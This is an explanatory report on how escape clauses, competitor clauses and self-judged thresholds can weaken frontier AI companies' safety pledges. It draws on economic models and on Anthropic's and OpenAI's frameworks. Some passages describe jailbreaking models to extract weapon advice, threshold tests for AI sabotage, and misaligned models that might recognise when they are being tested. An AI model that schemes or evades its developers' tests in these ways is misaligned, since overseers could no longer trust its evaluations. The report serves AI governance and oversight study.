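# Escape clauses, alternative compliance and revisable thresholds in frontier AI safety pledges

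## What AI companies have promised and where the promises can give way

In a frontier AI safety pledge, a developer of advanced AI publicly promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back when its protections fall short. Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a policy that the company itself writes and publishes. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments have brokered further promises, and a few have begun to turn them into law.

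All twelve frameworks include terms for revising them, but only eight set conditions for halting the development of a model. Other terms let a company replace one safeguard with another, or weaken its safeguards if a rival does. Such terms can be sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew what a dangerous model would look like three years later, but they can also let a company abandon most of what it promised.

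The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so the threshold moves each time someone builds a better model. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists preferred a fixed number for now, 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, which was also the cut-off in a 2023 US executive order. The Federation expected that number to change too.

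### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier for anyone with access to it.

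The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability. In the Carnegie example, a hypothetical attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give the attacker a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%.

The "then" has two parts because there are two ways to get the advice. A user can "jailbreak" the model by phrasing requests so that it breaks its own rules. A thief can also copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and remove the training that makes it refuse. So the developer promises to release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor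 keep such a model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Conditional promises appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can agree on them. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year expects the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks the worry is overblown expects to pay for little more than some testing.

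It is hard to tell whether the "if" in these pledges has come true. The decisive experiment, which nobody will run, would give novices some equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare those who had a model with those who didn't. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, much more often, question sets that are easier than the real job. A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't do the real job, although better prompting or extra tools might change the result. A good score doesn't settle whether it can. Some frameworks therefore add a buffer, requiring safeguards once a model seems close to having the ability.

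Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's latest rewrite of its safety framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A loosely worded threshold might well have allowed another company with the same evidence to wait for proof of danger.

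### The main instruments in order

- July 2023: Seven companies promised internal and external security testing before release and protection for unreleased model weights, as the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, the date in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and became the first company with a framework of this kind.
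- December 2023: OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France; four more have since joined.
- 2025: The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spelled out duties under the EU AI Act, and its signatories undertake to define measurable tiers of risk.
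- 2025 and 2026: California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 1, 2027.

The laws have not replaced the voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address California's law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also deals with its legal duties in separate documents. A legal duty to follow one document does not necessarily cover a promise made only in another.

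### Five kinds of flexibility

Suppose a developer has promised strong safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Five kinds of terms could weaken that promise. The sample clauses in italics are invented.

With a self-set and self-judged threshold, the company decides both where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it. Such a pledge might read: *We will apply our strongest safeguards once our safety team concludes that a model gives novices significant help.* Any threshold divides a continuum at some point, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares this to asking how many hot days make a heatwave. In this pledge, the problem is that "significant" is vague and the company gets to interpret it. The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint about Anthropic's original policy, which didn't define a "substantial" increase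 in risk: safeguards cost money, so a developer has a reason to interpret a vague threshold in its own favor.

Alternative compliance means meeting an obligation by a different measure that supposedly achieves the same result, or by paying a set sum. Such a clause might read: *Where a listed safeguard is impractical, we may adopt another that gives equivalent protection, or contribute $10 million to a biosecurity fund.* Substituting a safeguard can be harmless, or even an improvement, if someone competent checks that the protection is equivalent, but the payment leaves the model as dangerous as before. Google DeepMind's first framework contained a milder version of this clause. As the Carnegie Endowment noted, it allowed for "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, as an alternative to putting a model on hold.

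A competitor clause ties a company's safeguards to what its rivals do. It can allow the company to lower its safeguards to match those of another developer that releases a model with the same ability and weaker protections. The usual justification is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If one model that can coach a novice is already public, a second may add little. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and each may be right while the total risk keeps rising. The Federation of American Scientists compared this to carbon emissions, where no single company's output causes the sea to rise. Competitor clauses can also raise safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to match rivals' stronger protections under certain conditions.

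A revision clause sets out who may change a pledge, how, and with how much notice. A clause that reads *We may update this policy as the science develops and will post the current version on our website* does not prevent an update on the morning of a release. Companies use their revision clauses. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its beta with a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Sixteen months later, it was rewriting the framework again after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

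A reporting lag is the time between an event, such as a release or an incident, and its disclosure to outsiders. Under a pledge such as "We will publish our test results within ninety days of release," the public could use a model for up to three months while only the developer had seen its results. A lag doesn't release the developer from its promise, but it hides the use of the other four kinds of flexibility until it is too late for an objection to change the outcome.

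### When flexibility is a loophole

A loophole is a gap that the drafters did not intend. If the imaginary developer promised to test every model "before public release", its staff could use an untested model for months without breaking the promise. The Seoul definition of frontier AI may also contain a loophole. Read literally, it stops covering a model with a dangerous ability once the best models are far enough ahead, even though that model is as dangerous as before.

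Other gaps are deliberate. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that introduced the idea of these policies, advised developers to make them flexible. METR worried that cautious companies would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world worse off than having no policy at all. It therefore suggested an escape clause, a term that releases a developer from its promise when a stated condition holds. To use METR's version, the developer must believe that the risks from others' continued scaling are unacceptably high, and must have exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe.

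People can still disagree about whether a clause is flexibility or a loophole, and Anthropic's policy is the best example. Until February 2026, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always flagged that it might. Many readers nonetheless took the policy as a vow to pause unilaterally, "binding ourselves to the mast", and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI reach a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing that the company seemed to be making a binding commitment and failed to correct the people who read it that way. The drafters included the footnote deliberately to give the company flexibility, but it worked just like a loophole for anyone who had relied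 on the main text.

This reflects a disagreement about what a pledge is for. Karnofsky wanted the policies mainly as a source of pressure, because a company that has named a safety standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. That pressure doesn't require an ironclad promise. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. This is an insider's judgment, but it is plausible because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky also sees a drawback to rigid promises. If the drafters guess the future wrongly, staff end up satisfying the letter of a rule that no longer does much for safety.

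A legislator deciding whether a law is necessary needs assurance from the pledge that the company will not release a certain kind of model without certain protections. An escape clause can make that assurance worthless even if it does no harm to the pledge as a forcing function. The Federation of American Scientists warned that companies that look safety-conscious could weaken the case for regulation.

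Outsiders can rarely establish what the drafters meant, and the drafters' intent doesn't affect what the clause permits.

### Five questions for any pledge

It is more useful to ask how a pledge would work when keeping it hurts the company's business. Five questions cover most of this.

1. Who judges the trigger? It could be the company's own staff, a reviewer whom the company selects, or a regulator. Self-judgment distorts even an honest process, because declaring a threshold crossed sets off costly work. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for its rewrite: the old policy had rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had reached the next level.

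2. What does leaving cost? Under METR's escape clause a developer pays by announcing that its own models are unsafe. Under the invented competitor clause above it pays nothing. Reputation is the main price on offer in a voluntary scheme, and it depends on how the exit looks. Williams and Freund doubt that a published report which finds the risk unacceptable, yet justifies release anyway, would cause the outcry that a broken promise to pause would.

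3. Which way may revisions go? A pledge that the company can only tighten is a different thing from one that it can move in either direction. There are positions in between, such as allowing a weaker version only after a notice period, or only for models that the company has not yet built.

4. How soon do outsiders learn? If disclosure comes before a release, critics, customers and officials still have time to act. If it comes months afterwards, they can only assign blame. Anthropic now publishes its general risk reports every three to six months, with separate and faster updates for some new models.

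5. Who can demand performance? For a purely voluntary policy the answer is usually nobody outside the company, though staff, directors and journalists can make a breach unpleasant. California's law changes this by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But the thresholds in those frameworks, in the wording that METR quotes from the statute, are the ones "used by the large frontier developer". The state can hold a company to its line, and the company still chooses where to draw it.

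## Theory: when an escape clause strengthens a promise and when it empties it

Economists studied this problem in central banking decades before any AI company wrote a safety framework. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise later, since unexpected inflation raises employment for a while and an election may be near. Workers and firms expect this and build higher inflation into their wage contracts, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A promise with no exceptions would solve this, but holding inflation at 2% is poor policy during a war or a bank run.

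Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates a solution from a 1992 model. The government delegates monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can still dismiss the banker if it accepts a political penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can hold inflation down. The banker knows that in a crisis the government would accept the penalty, and so gives way just enough to keep the job. The government never has to use its override, yet policy still adjusts to large shocks. Lohmann's general advice is to make the penalty for deviating low enough that deviation is sometimes worthwhile, but high enough that it isn't always.

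### Putting a price on leaving

Trade negotiators can't foresee how hard their industries will later press for protection, so most trade agreements let a country suspend its concessions for a time. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that deal with each other repeatedly. In each period a government learns how much it would gain by raising its trade barriers. It can then keep to the agreement, accept a penalty k to suspend it for one period, or defect outright, after which the other side retaliates forever. Rosendorff and Milner show that an agreement with a moderate k outlasts one with no exit. They also argue that an agreement with such an exit is easier to sign, because neither side is locked into terms it may regret.

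An example with invented numbers shows how the price works. A developer promises to keep certain safeguards on its models. In nine years out of ten, compliance costs it $20 million. In the tenth it costs $500 million, perhaps because a rival has launched a competing product and the safeguards would delay the developer's own. Being trusted is worth $50 million a year in contracts and goodwill. If the developer breaks the promise outright, it permanently loses that trust starting the next year. It discounts the future at 10% a year.

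Complying with a rigid promise costs $68 million in an average year, which is more than the trust is worth. A developer that intended to keep the promise forever therefore wouldn't make it, and one that made it anyway would break it in the first bad year.

If leaving is free, the developer leaves every year, because leaving saves it $20 million even in an ordinary year. Presumably its customers would soon stop valuing the promise.

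If it can leave for a year at price k, the result depends on k:

| Price of leaving for one year | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 million | Pays and leaves | Pays and leaves |
| $20 million to $160 million | Complies | Pays, leaves and returns the next year |
| Over $160 million | Complies | Breaks the promise for good |

The lower limit on the exit price is the cost of complying in an ordinary year. The upper limit is $160 million, above which the developer does better to break the promise than to pay. At that price, the developer expects to net $16 million in an average future year, which is $50 million from trust minus $18 million for compliance and $16 million for exits. At a 10% discount rate, that stream is worth exactly $160 million.

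A price near the top of the range would keep the developer complying in more years than one near the bottom. In a year when compliance cost $100 million, a price of $120 million would keep the developer complying and a price of $25 million wouldn't. But the top of the range falls as the developer grows less patient. At a discount rate of 30%, it is $80 million. Rosendorff and Milner get the same result for governments, and it matters for any company that expects the next two years to decide its future.

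Their evidence from trade suggests that parties use an escape clause less when using it carries a penalty. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. The comparison is rough because the two provisions deal with different complaints, but it suggests that how hard a commitment is to escape depends on its easiest exit. The admission that METR's escape clause requires would be hard for a developer to make, but a developer that can get the same relief by editing its policy will never make it.

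### When the developer reports its own bad year

In the example so far, the developer pays k whatever its reasons. A pledge could instead excuse the developer without charge in a bad year. If an independent examiner confirms which years are bad, this works better than charging a price, because the developer leaves the pledge one year in ten, pays nothing and complies the rest of the time.

The arrangement fails if the developer makes that finding itself. A false report saves it $20 million in an ordinary year, and nobody outside can show that the report is false, so the developer reports a bad year every year and the promise again allows a free exit. The developer needn't lie outright, since a forecast of lost revenue can come to $100 million or $500 million depending on the assumptions.

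Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, prove the equivalent result for trade. When only the government itself can observe the political pressure on it, it will always claim enough pressure to use the clause, and a free escape clause adds nothing to the agreement. They then examine three ways of making a false claim costly:

- The government pays its trading partner whenever it uses the clause. In the developer's case, any price between $20 million and $160 million makes its report irrelevant, because it will pay only when the year really is bad. (Some electricity markets let suppliers pay a set price in place of complying, though there the price is meant to be a standing option.)
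- The government must wait before it can use the clause again. Suppose the developer can leave for free, but never two years running. A false claim now saves $20 million, but it leaves a one-in-ten chance that next year is a bad one with no exit available. The developer would then break a promise worth about $270 million to it. The expected loss is roughly $25 million in today's money, so honesty wins, though only just.
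- The government must raise its tariff to exactly the level in the clause, which is higher than it would want under mild pressure. METR's required announcement has a similar effect, since no developer wants to call its own work unsafe in an ordinary year.

Another approach is to pay for the examiner only when a party wants to cross a set limit. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a scheme in which governments set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap and must verify their circumstances before going above it. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum level of safeguards. A developer could choose any safeguards above the minimum without explaining itself, but would have to prove its case to an outsider before going below it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) reaches a similar design by considering a person who wants to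 save but expects both temptation and useful new information. The best rule for that person always includes a minimum level of saving.

### "I will if you will"

A competitor clause turns the pledge into a game between developers. Suppose two developers each decide in every round whether to keep a costly safeguard. Each earns 3 if both keep it and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that developer earns 4 and the other earns 0.

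In a single round, each player does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would have got if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has used a collective-action argument of this kind to explain why it moved away from unilateral promises.

The result changes when the choice is repeated. Suppose each developer adopts the rule "I will keep the safeguard as long as you do, and if you drop it I will drop it for good", and values each round half as much as the one before. Keeping the safeguard forever is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Dropping it now is worth 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 5. Each developer therefore keeps the safeguard, and would have no reason to do so without the competitor clause's threat that the other will drop it in response.

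The rule works only if each developer finds out promptly what the other has done. If a lapse is detected one round later, the developer that lapses earns 4 twice before the other responds. Lapsing is then worth 6.5, so restraint fails. If lapses are never detected, dropping the safeguard is worth 8. The condition in the clause then depends only on each side's suspicions about the other, and a competitor clause becomes a self-judged one. Rivals can probe a public model to see what it refuses to do, but they can't easily inspect the security of its weights or how staff use an unreleased version.

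Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same weakness in a fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate, and a firm that gets too far ahead of safety exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, and both hold back out of self-interest, without any promise, when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself. A conditional pledge seems most useful here, because each firm can learn from it which outcome the other expects. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

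*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who can adopt an AI system that binds them to cooperate. When the other party doesn't observe the choice, the adopter still has the disadvantage of being bound but can't draw any extra cooperation in return. A developer that keeps its promise where nobody can see it is in the same position.

People in experiments do seem to base their choices on what their opponent did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved a player ahead faster but raised the risk of a private setback. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice in one round raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next by more than 80%. Raising the maximum risk from 60%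 to 90% made no significant difference. The preregistered hypotheses failed and this pattern was found afterward, so it is suggestive at best. It fits the worry that one lapse, or one mistaken report of a lapse, can lead to others.

A third party might be able to police rivals that can't police each other. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), voluntary pledges led to good outcomes in every version of a short race, provided that peers or an institution punished those who broke them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests that developers might even ask for regulation. In one case it describes, two companies invest in the same AI model, one after the other. Both would gain if each invested more in safety, but the second would reduce its safety investment once the first had committed to its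 own. A legal minimum on both companies' safety investment can leave both better off and make the AI model safer.

### Promises that ask for little

Compliance can still be a misleading measure, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has hurt the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in another that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

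Governments also choose what to promise. Scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs and colleagues replied that these states had mostly promised what they would have done anyway. For instance, the second treaty from the US-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the distance between what it requires and what the parties would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. In their tariff model, a threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% tariff cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

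A developer's perfect record of keeping an AI pledge shows little about the pledge's effect without some estimate of what the developer would have done otherwise. A company that already tests its models for commercial reasons can keep a promise to test them without changing its behavior.

The depth of a promise also depends on the price of leaving it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, call the cost of reneging a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. The developer in the example might respond to a $150 million exit price by writing a weaker promise, with thresholds so high that it never has a bad year and always complies.

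Defenders of modest pledges can reply that shallow agreements sometimes deepen, because a first agreement gets the parties talking, develops methods of measurement and shows each side that it can trust the other. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, and name world trade and European integration as cases that deepened a good deal. In both cases, though, enforcement grew along with the obligations. A country that lost a dispute under the GATT could veto the ruling, whereas rulings under its successor, the World Trade Organization, take effect unless every member objects. A shallow AI pledge could well be a useful start, but the trade record gives little reason to expect it to deepen while its enforcement stays the same.

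### What the models take for granted

These results depend on conditions that a real pledge may not meet. Someone has to be able to check whether the trigger has occurred or, failing that, whether the promiser has paid. Downs and colleagues give an example from shipping. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Regulators then began to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. A capability threshold is more like the discharge limit than the tank requirement, because it is hard to check whether it has been crossed.

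The promiser must also face a penalty for using the escape clause. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an international institution confirms that a government has accepted the penalty, and the other governments retaliate if it hasn't. Where the only penalty is a loss of reputation, its size depends on who is watching. Lohmann points out that voters can do a government great harm but can tell only a few situations apart, while experts can follow a complicated excuse but have little power to punish. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money-supply targets, explained why to the specialists who followed them, and kept its reputation. A promise to pause is simple enough for a wide public to track. Judging whether a model gives novices "significant" help takes specialists, and a company can probably disappoint them without much harm to itself.

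Bad years also have to stay rare. If nine years in ten were bad, the developer in the example would use a $40 million exit that often. Competition could make bad years common for every AI company at once, since one rival's release may cause a bad year for all the others.

Finally, the parties have to expect to deal with each other again, because both the exit penalty and the competitor clause work by putting future gains at risk. A developer that expects one model to decide the race, or that may run out of money before the next one, has few future gains to lose, so there may be no penalty large enough to make it keep its promise.

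## What the company frameworks say: thresholds, judges and competitor clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to match their safeguards to what their models can do, but their requirements differ. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, mainly requires the company to assess its risks and publish its reasoning. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, bars the company from deploying a highly capable model until its safeguards are good enough.

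OpenAI applied that version to its Astra model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. It had announced the coming rewrite two weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was drafting rules for the safety documents it wants before any large training run continues.

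Other companies' frameworks may well differ on the points below. METR found many common elements across the industry's policies but described each policy as a distinct approach. Google DeepMind's framework is in its third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said covers more kinds of risk than the second.

### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It took this test partly from Meta's framework. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during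 development.

Anthropic has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the organizations that rely on them, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

Both companies describe the threshold for known weapons without numbers. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that the novice couldn't have got otherwise. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The Carnegie Endowment's example, by contrast, put the line at a 10% chance of success.

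The thresholds for automated AI research do include numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, for instance, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, whether observed or expected. Its example starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so achieving that in one year would count as doubling the pace. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more chips, caused much of the speed-up. Although the arithmetic is exact, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, because that can't be observed.

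Several of these thresholds compare a model with the tools of a fixed year. OpenAI measures help with known weapons against what was available in 2021. Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model helped a novice only slightly more than the best one already public, no model would ever give "meaningful" help compared with its predecessor, even though a novice with the tenth model would be far better off than a novice in 2021. With a fixed year, a rival's release can't raise the threshold. Such a release can still affect which safeguards a company thinks it needs, and both companies allow for that elsewhere.

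### Who declares a threshold crossed

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. Staff decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They run the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of it.

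A test score doesn't determine the finding by itself, because the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The committee would be right to discount a high score on a biology quiz if the model did well only because the questions were in its training data. But a company in a hurry could make the same complaint about a sound test, and OpenAI sets no standard of proof for overruling a test result.

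The committee only advises OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It can also act without the committee, which, in OpenAI's word, cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review a decision, and the full board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory committee's recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when leadership overrules them.

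Leadership also controls the resources for the work. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the framework guarantees an advisory committee but no particular number of people to do the testing.

Anthropic's procedure centers on a Risk Report covering its models as a group, which the company's experts draft and their colleagues criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterward, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

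The officer's jobs conflict, because the same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic has some safeguards. Staff can complain anonymously and can choose another executive to receive the complaint, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading public version.

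Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after the board gets it and asks for comments within 30 days, so their verdict can arrive after the decision, and they can't block anything. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but doesn't consider whether the results were safe.

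Both companies therefore judge for themselves whether their triggers have been met. How much this distorts their judgment probably depends on the consequences of declaring a trigger met. In early 2026, under its previous policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier research-automation threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It began writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models without waiting for a firm answer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the current version of the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, one day after the date on a system card that put its newest model below that threshold. By then, a declaration no longer required the company to stop. That may have made the declaration easier to make, although one case can't establish this.

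### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic's earlier policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. The company still uses the levels to describe protections it already has. For more capable models, it has dropped the lists as "overly rigid" and asks instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is under control.

The policy's first year illustrates the problem with naming measures in advance. The original text specified some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own. Anthropic used different tasks, which it considered a better test, and later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. If the new tasks were better, following the text would have made the testing worse. But Anthropic was judging its own change, which is the weak point of alternative compliance in general.

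Under the new standard for novel weapons, a developer should argue that even a well-funded group would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects this to require security at about the fourth level of a scale from RAND, an American research institute. But it lists the standard under recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for the same threshold is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

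Anthropic makes a firmer promise for known weapons. It will maintain or improve its current protections, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for the purpose, though it may change the details. Amador and colleagues' model supports this kind of minimum, but the company decides whether a replacement is equally strong. Anthropic must also keep safeguards described in its Risk Reports in place or report any deviation, generally in a later report. So it can change a safeguard first and explain afterward, provided it makes a strong attempt to avoid a lasting and significant increase in risk.

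Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument can look like. It makes eight main claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based respectively on earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad models, the training process and direct testing.

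Weaker findings can together make a strong case if they could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of the four lines of evidence, alone, would halve the odds of hidden misalignment. If they are independent, together they cut the odds to a sixteenth. If they share a blind spot, such as the model being able to tell when it is being tested, they may do little better than halve the odds. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations. A good reviewer of the argument could weigh it but an inspector with a checklist could not, so the quality of the reviewer matters much more under this standard than under a list.

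OpenAI's equivalent phrase is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff identify how a harm could occur, choose safeguards for each route, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. To protect against malicious users, they can make the model refuse, catch misuse before it does too much damage, or give access only to people they trust. A model that sometimes answers dangerous questions can therefore still pass. OpenAI gives long tables of examples but warns against reading them as "a definitive checklist" of what it will apply.

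The Astra release shows how much this leaves undecided. According to *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI combined these refusals with monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced features, and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. That may be right, but an outsider could not have known from the framework beforehand whether a release needed 90% or 99%, or how much monitoring could make up for a lower figure.

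Security is an exception. OpenAI writes that it "will require" certain practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock and regular third-party audits. Some items are too broad to check, such as following a general design philosophy, but an auditor can quickly verify others. A checkable list works best as a minimum beneath the broader argument, because a company could satisfy every checkable item and still have its model weights stolen.

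Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good safety argument, and concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company that makes the argument also decides whether it is strong enough.

### What a rival's conduct permits

OpenAI's competitor clause is section 4.3 of its framework. It applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area, but only under three conditions:

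- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Having to acknowledge an adjustment publicly slightly discourages OpenAI from using the clause, and the comparison with its rival stops it from becoming the least careful developer. The discouragement is weaker than under METR's original escape clause, because OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment but not call its own models unsafe. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

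A company can also take rivals into account under section 4.2, which governs the ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. The advisory committee considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. Section 4.2 contains none of section 4.3's three conditions. If a rival released a model that helps hackers and refuses few requests, the committee could invoke section 4.3 and recommend a publicly acknowledged reduction in safeguards, or it could find under section 4.2 that moderate safeguards are sufficient given what is already available. OpenAI may well intend the baseline only as background, but it doesn't explain how the two sections fit together. If both routes are open, section 4.3's conditions will rarely matter.

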